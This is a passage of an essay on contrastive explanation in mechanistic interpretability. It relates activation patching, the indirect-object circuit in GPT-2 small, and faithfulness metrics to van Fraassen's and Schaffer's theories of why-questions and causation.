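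The researcher can instead keep the landmark and change the relation, using "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" as the counterfactual prompt. The question then becomes why the model gives "Paris" rather than the new foil, "France". Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same change with the Colosseum. They explain that varying the landmark locates the parts of the model that process the landmark and recall facts about it, while varying the relation locates the parts that determine which fact to recall. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence would locate where the model stores the language, and might not affect the recall of facts.

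Part of this result is certain before the experiment, because each position in a transformer draws only on itself and earlier positions. The city prompt and the country prompt are identical up to the word "city", so every activation at "Tower" is the same in both runs, and swapping it changes nothing. With the Colosseum prompt, the two runs first differ at the landmark, so every difference between them originates there. A component at "Tower" that helps identify the landmark can therefore be a large part of the answer to "why 'Paris' rather than 'Rome'?" but no part of the answer to "why 'Paris' rather than 'France'?"

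The two answers may overlap at the last word, "of", because a late attention head that moves "Paris" to that position could have a different activation in either counterfactual run than in the original run.

The foil also has to suit the counterfactual prompt. If the researcher changes "city" to "country" but keeps "Rome" as the foil, the metric may barely change, because Rome is no better an answer when the question is about the Eiffel Tower's country. Patching would then have almost no difference to attribute to the components.

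### Causation with four places

The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer has argued that causation itself has two contrasts. *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics* (Weber and De Bal, 2015) quotes his 2005 formulation, "c rather than C* causes e rather than E*", where C* and E* are sets of alternative events. When each set has only one member, the formula becomes "c rather than c* causes e rather than e*".

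Most philosophers assume that causation relates just two things, a cause and an effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* also lists two forms with three places. One, which van Fraassen's work inspired, is "c causes e rather than e*", and the other, based on work by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, is "c rather than c* causes e". Dividing a logit difference among the components of a single run, as in the Paris and Rome table earlier, fits the form with only an effectual contrast. The researcher names a foil but no alternative value for the component. Activation patching fills all four places:

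| Place | In the patching experiment |
|---|---|
| c | the head's activation on the Eiffel Tower prompt |
| c* | the head's activation on the Colosseum prompt |
| e | the model favours "Paris" over "Rome" |
| e* | the model favours "Rome" over "Paris" |

In *Causal Contextualism*, Schaffer uses an example from Hitchcock to show that whether an event counts as a cause can depend on the alternative it is compared with. A railway switch has three settings. "Broken" leads to disaster, "local" takes the train slowly to the station, and "express" takes it there swiftly. Someone sets the switch to "local" and the passengers arrive. Setting it to "local" rather than "broken" caused them to arrive, but setting it to "local" rather than "express" did not, since they would have arrived either way.

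The measured effect of patching an attention head can depend on which landmark the researcher patches from. If the original prompt is about a landmark in Paris, the researcher might patch from "The Louvre is in the city of". Because the Louvre is also in Paris, patching a head that passes on the landmark's city may barely change the output, and "Paris" stays well ahead of "Rome". Patching the same head from a prompt about the Colosseum can have a large effect.

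Schaffer also offers a test: c rather than c* causes e rather than e* if and only if, typically, e* would have occurred had c* occurred. A patched run makes c* occur in one component, while the rest of the network starts from the clean prompt. In the example, the head fails the test because the metric is +1 with the Colosseum activation in place, so "Paris" still scores higher than "Rome" and e* does not occur. Replacing the whole prompt passes the test, because the metric then falls to −4.

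But the effect can also be the size of one city's lead over the other. The head's activation did cause a lead of 4 rather than 1, just as setting the switch to "local" rather than "express" caused the passengers to arrive slowly rather than swiftly. Researchers usually report effects by degree like this. Saying "this head causes the model to answer 'Paris'" would then overstate the result, because there may be no single head that can reverse the answer on its own.

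Schaffer's definition allows sets of alternatives, and researchers likewise often average over many counterfactual prompts. *Causation and contrast classes* argues that using such sets works only in "uniform" cases, where all or none of the alternative causes lead suitably to the alternative effects. The Colosseum and the Louvre do not form a uniform set. If patching from the Colosseum lowers the metric by 3 and patching from the Louvre lowers it by 0, the average of 1.5 is not the effect for either landmark.

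Schaffer notes that in ordinary speech, each of the two contrasts in a causal claim needs a separate source, and he knows of no general procedure for recovering them from context. In a patching experiment, the researcher has to specify both contrasts before the code will run, but a report of the result that omits them is still ambiguous.

### Corresponding events in two runs

Patching gives a precise meaning to "corresponding" in Lipton's difference condition. An activation corresponds to the activation of the same component at the same position in the other run, so no one has to judge whether two events are similar enough. If the two values are equal, the component is like syphilis in the comparison of Jones with Doe, and swapping the activations leaves the output unchanged.

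This definition works only if the prompts line up token by token. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. If the model splits "Eiffel Tower" into a different number, all the later words shift, so the same position holds different words in the two runs.

A researcher can still match tokens by their role, for example the last token of one landmark's name with the last token of the other's. Lincroft and colleagues copy a layer 20 activation at "Tower" into the Colosseum run, and the model's answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". The match is sensible, but it rests on a judgement about which tokens have the same role, and any extra tokens have no counterpart.

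Researchers can avoid prompts of unequal length by filling templates with single-token names, as Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did in *Interpretability in the Wild*. But even when prompts have equal length, it isn't always clear which activations correspond. In "When Mary and John went to the store" and "When John and Mary went to the store", the activation at "Mary" in the first prompt could correspond to the activation at the same position in the second, where "John" appears, or to the activation at "Mary" in its new position. The usual definition matches activations by position. This changes the name at a fixed position, which is useful for finding where the model represents a name. Matching by name would compare the same name at different positions.

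Wang and colleagues faced a related problem when they averaged activations over many sentences. The same position can hold a subject in one template and a verb in another, so they averaged only over sentences made from the same template.

### Patching in both directions

In the example, the researcher put an activation from the counterfactual run into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this *noising*. It shows which activations the model needs to keep its original behaviour. The reverse, *denoising*, puts a clean activation into the counterfactual run to test whether that is enough to restore the original behaviour.

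If the head added a fixed amount to the metric on each prompt, noising and denoising would shift the metric by the same amount. Noising lowers it from +4 to +1, so denoising would raise it from −4 to −1, and each shift would be 3/8 of the gap between +4 and −4. If denoising instead raises it only to −3, which is 1/8 of the gap, the head's effect depends on what the other components are doing.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain such disagreements with a small circuit in which component C combines signals from A and B to produce the output. Both signals are correct in the clean run and wrong in the counterfactual run.

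| Arrangement | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | breaks the behaviour | does not restore it |
| C needs only one of A and B | does not break it | restores it |

In the first arrangement, an AND gate, noising finds A and B, and denoising finds neither. In the second, an OR gate, denoising finds both and noising finds neither. Patching C has an effect in both arrangements, whichever method is used. Both arrangements occur in real transformers, where a later head may depend on an earlier one, and a spare component may do the same job as another.

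Noising and denoising answer different contrastive questions. Noising starts from the Eiffel Tower run, where the fact is "Paris" and the foil is "Rome". Denoising starts from the Colosseum run, where fact and foil are reversed. Both use the same two activations, but the cause in one is the alternative in the other. When A and B form an AND gate, A's signal explains why the behaviour occurs on the clean prompt, since the behaviour would stop without it. A's wrong signal does not by itself explain why the behaviour is missing on the counterfactual prompt, because B's signal is wrong there too.

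A second example from Heimersheim and Nanda is a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when it detects both words there. The counterfactual prompts are random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head brings back "Nobel" but not "Peace".

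The head may still be important even though denoising the neuron succeeds, because the neuron's clean value already includes the head's contribution, and restoring one restores the other.

A narrower contrast removes the disagreement about the head. If the counterfactual prompt replaces only "Nobel" and keeps "Peace", restoring the head supplies the only missing input, so denoising identifies the head. Denoising can miss an input to an AND gate only when the two prompts differ in more than one of the gate's inputs.

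### What to put in place of an activation

The replacement value doesn't have to come from a second prompt. *Zero ablation* sets the activation to zero, and *mean ablation* sets it to its average over a collection of inputs. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes that researchers have used both, but it favors values from another input because more interpretability projects have used them. It also cites a 2022 argument that zeros and means take the model too far from activations it could actually have.

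Each replacement value is a different c*, so the measured effect depends on which one is used. Suppose the head in the example affects the metric only through its own term in the running sum. Again using invented numbers, suppose it contributes +2 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, −1 on the Colosseum prompt, +2 on the Louvre prompt, and +0.5 on average over many landmarks.

| Replacement value | Metric after replacement | Fall from +4 |
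|---|---|---|
| from the Colosseum prompt | +1 | 3 |
| from the Louvre prompt | +4 | 0 |
| mean over many landmarks | +2.5 | 1.5 |
| zero | +2 | 2 |

These results are all correct, because each compares the Eiffel Tower activation with a different alternative. The fall of 3 is the effect of having that activation rather than the Colosseum activation, and the fall of 1.5 is the effect of having it rather than an average landmark's activation. The fall of 2 is harder to describe in terms of landmarks, because there may be no prompt on which the head's activation is zero.

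Wang and colleagues explain that taking the mean over a collection of inputs removes whatever varies among them, such as which name a head is passing on, and keeps whatever is constant, such as the fact that the head is passing on a name. The choice of collection therefore determines the contrast class. For example, an average over landmarks keeps the information that the input is a landmark, which an average over all kinds of text would remove.

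Researchers can also create a counterfactual run by adding random noise to the starting vectors of the clean prompt. They then restore clean activations to see which ones bring back the answer. This method needs no second prompt, but it works only if the noise is strong enough. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, noise slightly weaker than in the original experiments can leave the model still able to answer correctly, leaving nothing to restore.

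### Single paths and faster estimates

Ordinary patching measures a component's total effect, including its effect through later components. *Path patching* separates these routes by sending the replacement value to only one chosen destination and keeping the original value on every other route. Wang and colleagues devised their version to find the attention heads that affect the logits directly. They counted routes through MLP layers as direct, but did not let the change pass through other attention heads.

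Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements of heads that look alike under ordinary patching. In one, head A affects the output only through head B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B also responds to A by strengthening or weakening the signal. Path patching reveals the direct link from A to the output, which exists only in the second arrangement. It does this by treating as the cause only what one component passes to another, rather than the component's whole activation.

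The cost of all these experiments grows with the number of components, since each patch needs its own run of the model. In *attribution patching*, a gradient replaces the separate runs. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, estimates the effect of putting a clean activation into the counterfactual run as

effect ≈ (a(clean) − a(counterfactual)) · ∂m/∂a,

where a is the component's activation, m is the metric, and the researcher takes the gradient in the counterfactual run. Two forward runs and one backward run, which computes all the gradients together, give the estimates for every component. For each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, Nanda puts the saving at a factor of about 30,000. He concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would not patch everything one piece at a time. He also recommends the method for finding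 candidates that more rigorous experiments can then check.

The formula assumes that the metric changes linearly with the activation. According to Nanda, this is a decent approximation for the output of a single head but a bad one for the whole residual stream at a position. For example, let a be an activation that is 0 in the counterfactual run and 1 in the clean run, and let the metric be m = −4 + 8a². Patching the clean activation into the counterfactual run raises m from −4 to +4, an effect of 8. The gradient is 16a, which is 0 in the counterfactual run, so attribution patching estimates no effect. Using the gradient from the clean run would give an estimate of 16, twice the true value.

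One remedy is to average the gradient along the line between the two activations. In the calculation, the gradient 16a averages 8 between 0 and 1, which is the correct answer. *EAP-IG* (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) applies this to a network's *edges*, the connections through which one component affects another. Like the patching it approximates, it needs two endpoints, and changing them changes the line it averages over.

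### Circuits and faithfulness

Patching components one by one produces a list of candidates. To test whether some of them together form the circuit for a behaviour, researchers keep their clean activations, give everything outside the circuit its replacement values, and see how much of the behaviour is left. The standard measure of faithfulness is

F(C) = [m(C) − m(counterfactual)] / [m(clean) − m(counterfactual)],

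where m(C) is the metric when only circuit C keeps its clean activations. If a proposed circuit for "Paris" rather than "Rome" scores +3, its faithfulness is (3 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 87.5%. A circuit with nothing in it scores 0%, and the whole network scores 100%. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, use the same formula, with counterfactual prompts that keep the general structure of the clean ones but alter the information relevant to the task.

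The 87.5% is a share of the difference between the two runs, not of everything the model does on the clean prompt. The components outside the circuit still behave as they would for the Colosseum, and they may still supply English grammar and the prediction that a city will come next. A circuit can therefore score 87.5% without including any component that makes the model name a city. If the outside components' activations were replaced with zeros instead, the same circuit might fail without their contribution.

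A score can also exceed 100%, because some heads reduce the metric on the clean prompt and a circuit that leaves them out can favour the fact more strongly than the whole network does. A researcher could reach 100% by omitting half the helpful heads along with all the harmful ones, a problem that Heimersheim and Nanda called unsolved. They mention a metric that compares the model's whole output distribution instead of two logits. It penalises deviations in both directions, but it also registers changes unrelated to the question.

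They recommend different contrasts for finding a circuit and for confirming it. Small changes to the prompt help a researcher see what each component tracks. Counterfactual prompts used for confirmation should vary everything the proposed circuit is supposed to handle, because a component will seem unnecessary if the information it carries stays the same.

In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) used EAP-IG to look for circuits behind refusal and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user). They state the counterfactual and the target for every circuit they report, and they count a circuit as faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the difference between the endpoints. They write that one kind of circuit in their study "depends on these endpoints", so they do not assume that it shows how the model normally forms the representation.

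### The indirect-object circuit

In the best-known example of circuit analysis, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, performs *indirect object identification*. For example, the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the person who receives the drink. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects.

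Their metric was the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject, which is "Mary" minus "John" in this sentence. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

The contrast sentences had the same form but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so there is no single plausible recipient for the drink. Path patching used counterfactual activations from individual sentences of this kind, while knocking heads out entirely used averages over such sentences.

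Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, first using path patching to find a few heads in the last layers with a strong direct effect on the logits. Three of them, the *name mover heads*, mostly attend to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to. To check the copying, the researchers calculated what each head would add to the logits if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads lower the logit of the name they attend to.

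The next question was why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Patching the paths into the name movers revealed four heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero). These *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) draw on the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to that name. They depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition. The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, and its main steps amount to finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other.

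Wang and colleagues refined this account by changing the contrast. The repetition-detecting heads could pass the S-inhibition heads the repeated name or the position of its first occurrence. Patching the repetition-detecting heads with activations from sentences in which the position signal differed caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that the researchers saw when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When the name differed but the positions stayed the same, patching caused less than 8% of that drop. The repetition-detecting heads therefore mainly pass on the position. The researchers needed both sets of sentences to separate the two signals.

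With everything outside the circuit knocked out, the average logit difference was 0.46 below that of the full model. Wang and colleagues divided this gap by the full model's average of 3.56 and reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. Unlike the later formula, their calculation does not subtract a counterfactual score. The two formulas should give nearly the same result here, because averages over unrelated names carry no information about whether the answer is "Mary" or "John", so the counterfactual score should be close to zero.

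The circuit was incomplete despite its high faithfulness. When the researchers knocked out all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because *backup* heads took over. Even with eight of these included in the circuit, a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. The circuit also relies on the MLP layers, which the researchers left intact and did not count as part of it. When they did knock out every MLP layer after the first, the model could not do the task at all.

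The account did lead to a successful prediction. If the model avoids a name because it is repeated, repeating "Mary" as well should make the model more likely to choose the wrong name. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the share of cases in which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Inserting another mention of "John" instead reduced the share to 0.4%. They acknowledged that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

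### What "Mary rather than John" leaves out

The model favours "Mary" over "John" 99.3% of the time, but it gives "Mary" an average probability of only 49%. With a logit difference of 3.56, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John" (exp(3.56) ≈ 35), so "John" gets only one or two percent. Roughly half of the probability goes to other tokens, and the circuit was not meant to explain why "Mary" beats those. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small on the task. This lower figure would make sense if a correct answer there has to beat every other token, not only the other name.

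Neither of the researchers' contrasts explains why the model predicts a name at all. A component that raises the logits of all names equally does not affect the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". The sentences about Alice, Bob and Charlie also call for a name, so the same component should behave much the same in both runs. Nanda makes this point about a similar experiment, in which the counterfactual prompt changes only who gives the bag to whom. That experiment does not show how the model recognises the task or that it should look for names, and this is "by design".

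Nanda also gives a real example similar to the imagined component that raised the score of "is" on every prompt. "John" is a more common token than "Mary", and a fixed term in GPT-2 small raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary" on every prompt. This term cannot explain why the model gives different names for two prompts. Nanda removes it from the average by also running each pair of prompts with their roles swapped.

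Heimersheim and Nanda list several counterfactual prompts for "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", and each reveals something different.

| Names in the counterfactual prompt | What differs | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | who receives the milk, and where that name first stands | the value and position of the indirect object |
| Mary and John … Mary | who receives the milk, but not where that name first stands | the value alone |
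| John and Mary … Alice | no name is repeated | the detection of a repeated name |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | all names, and none is repeated | all components relevant to choosing the name |

In every row, the next word should still be a person's name. To study why the model predicts a name at all, a researcher could compare "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "When Mary and John went to the store, John took a walk to", and use "the" as the foil. The two prompts are identical until "gave" and "took". The heads that detect the repeated name do so at the second "John", before the prompts differ, so their activations there are the same in both runs. Patching them would therefore have no effect, even though they are central to why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John".

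## The view that the investigator chooses the contrast

Two researchers who compare the sentence about Mary and John with different counterfactual prompts may report different attention heads for the same output. On the view that the investigator chooses the contrast, their findings need not conflict, because they asked different questions and nothing in the network determines which question is the right one.

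### Topic, contrast class and relevance relation

Van Fraassen (1980) developed this view most fully in *The Scientific Image*. He held that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to be a theory of why-questions.

One of van Fraassen's examples is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The asker may want to know why Adam ate it rather than someone else, why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit in the garden, or why he ate it rather than giving it back to Eve untouched. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to the third question but not to the second. Van Fraassen traced the point to unpublished work that Bengt Hansson circulated in 1974, and mentioned that the philosopher Alan Garfinkel had made it too.

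Garfinkel, who according to *50 words for snow 6*, a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, arrived at a contrastive account independently of van Fraassen, used the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton. A priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that that's where the money is. The priest wanted to know why he robs banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robs banks rather than other places. (The real Sutton denied ever having said it, according to Snopes.)

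In van Fraassen's theory a why-question has three parts:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩.

P is the *topic*, the fact. X is the contrast class, which for him includes P as well as the alternatives. R is the *relevance relation*, which determines what kind of factor the asker wants to hear about. The words of a question usually give only the topic, and context has to supply the other two.

The relevance relation is easiest to see when the contrast stays the same. A father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son says that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. This sounds cheeky, because the father presumably wanted an answer like "we're expecting company". But if they are rewiring the house and the father fears a short circuit, the same answer is what he needs. In both cases he is asking why the light is on rather than off, but a different kind of answer is relevant.

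Questions about a language model have the same ambiguity. Someone who asks "Why 'is' rather than 'are'?" may want to know which word in the prompt mattered, which attention head carried the information, or which training text led the model to make verbs agree with their subjects. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have already narrowed the question by looking for components, but they still have to choose between, for example, heads and learned features.

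A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It is true if P is true, every other member of X is false, A is true, and A bears the relevance relation R to P and X. The word "because" means only that A is relevant. How good the answer is depends on other factors too, including how strongly A favours P over the other members of X.

Van Fraassen was less confident in this last part of his theory and gave no formula for favouring. His illustration applies well to a language model. Out of a thousand possible outcomes, ten have a probability of 0.099 each, and the other 990 share what remains. Once we learn A, the first outcome has a probability of 0.090 and every other outcome has about 0.0009. A has made the first outcome slightly *less* probable, but that outcome is now about 99 times as probable as any other. If the outcomes were tokens, the first token's logit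 lead over the nine that began with the same probability would have risen from 0 to about 4.6. A component with this effect would be a good answer to "why this token rather than that one?", but a researcher who measured only the token's probability would conclude that the component worked slightly against the output. For a single foil, the logit difference provides the measure of favouring that van Fraassen did not specify.

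### One run, many questions

A researcher can change the foil and ask a new question about the same run, with the same weights, activations and logits. So if two researchers ask about different foils, the difference between their questions cannot come from the run.

The network's logits determine which token ranks second, but the investigator still decides whether to use that token as the foil. Someone studying grammatical agreement, for example, will ask about "are" even if "was" has a higher logit.

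More knowledge of the network wouldn't settle the choice either, if van Fraassen is right about omniscience. He argued that an omniscient being with no particular interests would never have a why-question. It would have all the information needed to answer anyone else's, but that information would be an explanation only in relation to a question, just as a person is older only in relation to someone else. He therefore rejected the idea that context matters only because people can't take in the complete explanation of an event. A researcher who has a network's weights and enough computing power is close to omniscient about that network.

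Van Fraassen also used an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, in which several experts explain a death on the road. The physician cites a haemorrhage, the barrister the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder a defect in the brakes, and the civic planner the tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen argued that the experts differ in what they hold fixed, and not only in which cause they pick from a common list. The planner holds the faulty brakes fixed and considers what would have happened with a clear view of the road, while the carriage-builder holds the shrubbery fixed and considers better brakes.

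Before getting any result from activation patching, a researcher also has to choose whether to vary the landmark or the relation.

Even van Fraassen's theory limits the choice. A why-question presupposes that its topic is true and that the other members of the contrast class are false, so "Why did the model answer 'Paris' rather than a French city?" is a mistake, because Paris is a French city. There is also little point in asking why a model answers correctly when it doesn't. GPT-2 small gets only 6% of the simple multiple-choice questions in one recent benchmark right, so for most of them it gives no correct answer to explain.

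### How a benchmark fixes the question

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built that benchmark, *MIB*, to set a common standard for methods that locate circuits and methods that match parts of a network to variables in a simpler causal model. They observe that the counterfactual input largely defines the task, and conclude that everyone must use the same mapping from each instance to its counterfactual. Otherwise two methods might score differently because they were tested on different tasks.

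One of their multiple-choice items states that a box is brown and asks what colour a box is. The options are A for gray, B for black, C for white and D for brown, so the correct answer is "D". For this task and for ARC, a set of school science questions, some counterfactual inputs change the order of the options, others change the symbols in front of them, and still others change the meaning of the text. The following versions, invented for illustration, show each kind of change.

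| Change to the prompt | Correct answer | What differs between the runs |
|---|---|---|
| "black" and "brown" trade places in the list | B | where the right colour stands, and so its letter |
| the letters A to D become W to Z | Z | the symbols, but not the order of the colours |
| "A box is brown" becomes "A box is black" | B | the colour of the box |

If the researchers swap the answer options, the two prompts are identical up to the end of the question, so patching can't detect whatever the model does at those positions to represent the box as brown. If they instead change the box's color to black, the runs differ from that word on, and patching can detect it. In both cases the fact is "D" and the foil is "B", so saying that the researchers explained "why D rather than B" doesn't specify which of these two questions they answered.

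Mueller and colleagues make a similar point about the sentences with Mary and John. If the counterfactual prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which is different from producing the right name.

Their metric is the difference between the logits of two tokens, the correct answer to the original prompt and the correct answer to the counterfactual one, so whoever chooses the counterfactual prompt also chooses the foil. Some of the benchmark's counterfactual inputs leave the correct answer unchanged. The metric would always be zero for those inputs, because fact and foil would be the same token. The researchers admit that no metric is perfect and that the metric, like the counterfactual input, defines the task.

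Even after they had fixed the inputs and the metric, they found two purposes that called for different scores. They measure faithfulness, f, for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and summarise the results in two ways:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk,

where Cₖ is the circuit that contains a proportion k of the connections. A higher CPR is better, while the best possible CMD is 0. A faithfulness above 1, which a circuit can reach by leaving out harmful heads, improves its CPR but makes its CMD worse. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR to those who want to find what promotes a behaviour, and CMD to those who want to explain the whole algorithm, including the parts that work against it. They regard both aims as valid.

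All this fits van Fraassen's picture but doesn't prove it. Even if each task had one correct counterfactual, a benchmark would still need to fix the mapping to make scores comparable. Mueller and colleagues also call their counterfactual inputs "meaningful", which suggests that some alternatives would not be. Their work does establish that several reasonable contrasts were available for the same item and that someone had to specify which one to use.

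### Concepts, levels and precision

An explanation also has to be useful to someone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that explanations are compressions that help people understand. An account of a network's behaviour is shorter than a full record because it exploits regularities. A zip file is also shorter than the original, but they doubt that it generally gives anyone a better understanding.

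If so, the best explanation presumably depends partly on which concepts its reader has. For example, "The model matches the verb to the subject" compresses a great deal of behaviour, but only for a reader who knows what a subject is.

It also depends on the level at which that person wants to understand the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and its physical implementation. For neural networks, researchers already know essentially everything about the implementation, which consists of matrix multiplications on computer chips. Someone who asks how the model performs a task and is told about matrix multiplications doesn't get the explanation they wanted, like the father on the porch.

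The investigator also chooses how precise the explanation must be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to the extent that the activations it implies closely match the network's activations on some distribution of inputs. A researcher has to specify the inputs and how close the match must be. An explanation of "is" and "are" might match the activations to within 10% on short sentences, but not to within 1%, and not even to within 10% on sentences with several clauses.

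These points support the view that interpretation depends on the interpreter, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi are not relativists about it. They hold that the network contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers try to extract. On this view, two readers could need descriptions of the same explanation at different levels of detail.

### Can anything explain anything?

In the best-known criticism of van Fraassen's theory, Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, complained that it places no restriction on the relevance relation R, so an asker can make anything relevant by choosing a suitable R. Their example is the question why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day of that year, with astral influence as the relevance relation. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets would then be a relevant answer. Lloyd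 and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, report the general result that, under the theory, any true statement could in some context be the sole explanation of any other.

In van Fraassen's defense, he wrote that no factor is relevant to an explanation unless it is scientifically relevant, and that context only selects among the factors that pass this test. Lloyd and Anderson conclude that he would reject the question about Kennedy, as Kitcher and Salmon do, because astrology is not an accepted scientific theory.

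They illustrate the rule with a group of people of whom only one developed lung cancer. Someone asks why that person did, and wants an answer in terms of smoking history. Jane, whose biomedical theory counts smoking as relevant, replies that the patient smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick firmly believes that smoking is irrelevant. If he got this belief from a tarot reader, he can't reject the question and can at most say he doesn't know the answer. He may reject it only if he justifiably holds a scientific theory on which smoking is irrelevant.

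This reply makes relevance depend on the theories that a community has good reason to hold. Lloyd and Anderson accept the consequence that a community with no scientific grounds for excluding astral influence ought not to reject the question about Kennedy. Someone who thinks that the stars were irrelevant whatever anyone believed will want more, and according to Kitcher and Salmon, van Fraassen cannot easily provide it. Any constraint strong enough to prevent "anything goes" would commit him to an objective virtue of theories beyond their agreement with what we observe, and he rejected such virtues.

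Researchers who study a neural network are better placed because they can intervene on it. Someone might claim that a model gives "is" after "The key to the cabinets" because the prompt has an odd number of letters (19). Researchers can test this by deleting the final "s", which leaves 18. If the model still gives "is", the odd number made no difference between these two prompts, even if the asker wanted an answer about letters. Likewise, if swapping a head's activation does not change the logit difference at all, no choice of relevance relation can make that activation the thing that made the difference in that swap.

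Such tests don't depend on which theory the researcher's community accepts. They also make Kitcher and Salmon's dilemma less of a problem. Nobody can observe what would have happened to Kennedy if the stars had been different, but researchers can observe the output of a patched run as well as that of the original run. Even an empiricist who asks only that theories fit the observations can therefore require an explanation of a network to fit the patched outputs.

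However, interventions limit the possible answers to a question much more than they limit the choice of question. In the earlier example, replacing one head's activation lowered the metric by 3, 0, 1.5 or 2, depending on the replacement value, and none of these results shows which value to use.

### Once the question is complete

James Woodward and Lauren Ross point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* that explanation depends on interests in the harmless sense that one audience may want to know about the photoelectric effect and another about why the sun deflects starlight. No theory of explanation needs to deny this. The serious claim would be that, even after someone has fully specified what is to be explained, whether a given account explains it still depends on interests. Woodward and Ross think it natural to read van Fraassen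 as making this claim.

In a note to the same entry, they describe how this dependence on context can disappear. "Why is the conductor bent?" seems to have different correct answers in different contexts. But if the question is why this conductor is bent while certain others are straight, whether an answer accounts for the difference is arguably an objective matter. Context affected the answer only while the question was incomplete. A thoroughly pragmatic theory therefore needs a contextual element that remains after everything in the context has been made explicit.

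In van Fraassen's story of the tower and the shadow, the explanation of the tower's height seems to vary with the audience, but only until the question specifies that we want the builder's reasons. Normally the height of a tower explains the length of its shadow, and not the reverse. In the story, the owner has killed the maid he loved, and he builds a tower where he killed her, high enough for its shadow to cover the terrace where he first declared his love. Here the shadow does seem to explain the height. By van Fraassen's own account, however, the change is from one sort of cause to another, namely a person's desires. The owner's wish for a long shadow came before the tower and led him to build it high.

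The complete question for a patching experiment specifies the clean prompt, the counterfactual prompt, the fact and the foil, the component, the replacement value, the run that receives it, and the metric. Two people who agree on all of these will get the same number, apart from rounding errors, whatever their interests in the model. They may still disagree about whether 3/8 of the change is enough to call a head "the explanation", but that depends on a threshold, which they can also specify.

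If an explanation is relative to a question, an output has no single explanation until someone says what they want explained. Two different circuits for the same output can then both be right if they answer different questions, though only experiments can show how often different contrasts lead to different circuits. But investigators still can't choose the answers. Wang and colleagues chose to ask why GPT-2 small favours "Mary" over "John", but they had to find out by experiment that the name mover heads copy the names they attend to, and the experiments could have shown otherwise.

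The view also does not imply that all questions are equally worth asking. If a developer needs to know whether a model refuses a request because the request is toxic or merely because it mentions a demographic group, it makes sense to compare that request with a harmless one that mentions the same group. Random words would be a poor comparison here because of the developer's purpose. Anyone who thinks that the contrast is not the investigator's to choose has to find something in the network, its training or its task that makes one contrast better than another.

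## The view that the network, its training or its task supplies the contrast

On the view opposed to van Fraassen's, an investigator can choose the wrong contrast for a network, because the network, its training or its task determines what to compare its outputs with.

A contrast counts as fixed by the network only if it meets three conditions. First, we can work it out from the network, its training or its task without knowing who is asking or why. Second, something in how the network works, or in how training shaped it, favours the rule that picks the foil over other rules that are just as easy to apply. This excludes arbitrary rules such as "take the next token in the vocabulary list", which give a definite foil for every output but explain nothing. Third, researchers who use a different contrast are making a mistake about the network, not just asking a different question.

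### The output layer

The last step of a language model, softmax, is itself a comparison among all the tokens. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log p(i) = z(i) − log [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … ].

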